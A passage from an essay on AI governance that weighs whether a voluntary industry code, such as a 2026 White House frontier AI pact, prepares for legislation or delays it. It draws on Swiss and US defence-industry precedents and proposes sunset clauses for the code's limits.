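A code can prepare for a law by working out the details. Legislators who want to require logs need to know what a log should contain, how long to keep it and what it costs, and they would learn this from a few years of audits. The Code for security companies dates from 2010, and by 2015 Swiss law required companies to join it. American arms makers adopted their ethics code in 1986, and in 2008 the government made such codes compulsory for larger contracts. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, sees the White House pact as a step towards a standard for self-regulation, and the pact mentions that its measures might become law.

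A code could also be updated faster than legislation. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters in September that technological progress had made the proposals of an earlier congressional task force on AI "obsolete". The body overseeing the code could revise an error limit in a few months, though the Association's experience with technology shows that it might take years.

The arms makers' history can also support the opposite argument. For 22 years the Pentagon invited companies to disclose their own violations. Few did, and having a voluntary system made it easier to leave things as they were. The White House pact has already begun to serve a similar purpose. Duball calls it a stopgap for legislation that Trump continues to oppose. The signatories and the administration disagree about what was signed. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that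 Amodei called the pact only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the work as finished.

A code is most likely to delay legislation when a legislature is already considering a bill, as Congress is now, because the bill's opponents can cite the code as a reason to wait. In a country where nobody has proposed a law, there is no bill to delay, and the code may serve as the first draft of one. The same code could therefore help in Switzerland or the Netherlands but do harm in the United States.

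Suppliers could reduce that harm by having the code's limits on use expire after three years unless the overseeing body published enough evidence from audits and complaints to justify renewing them. This would stop a failing code from standing in for a law indefinitely. Members could also promise to support legislation with the same limits. American antitrust law generally lets competitors lobby together, even where it would forbid them to refuse a customer together. A law would also protect each member from losing the contract to the others.
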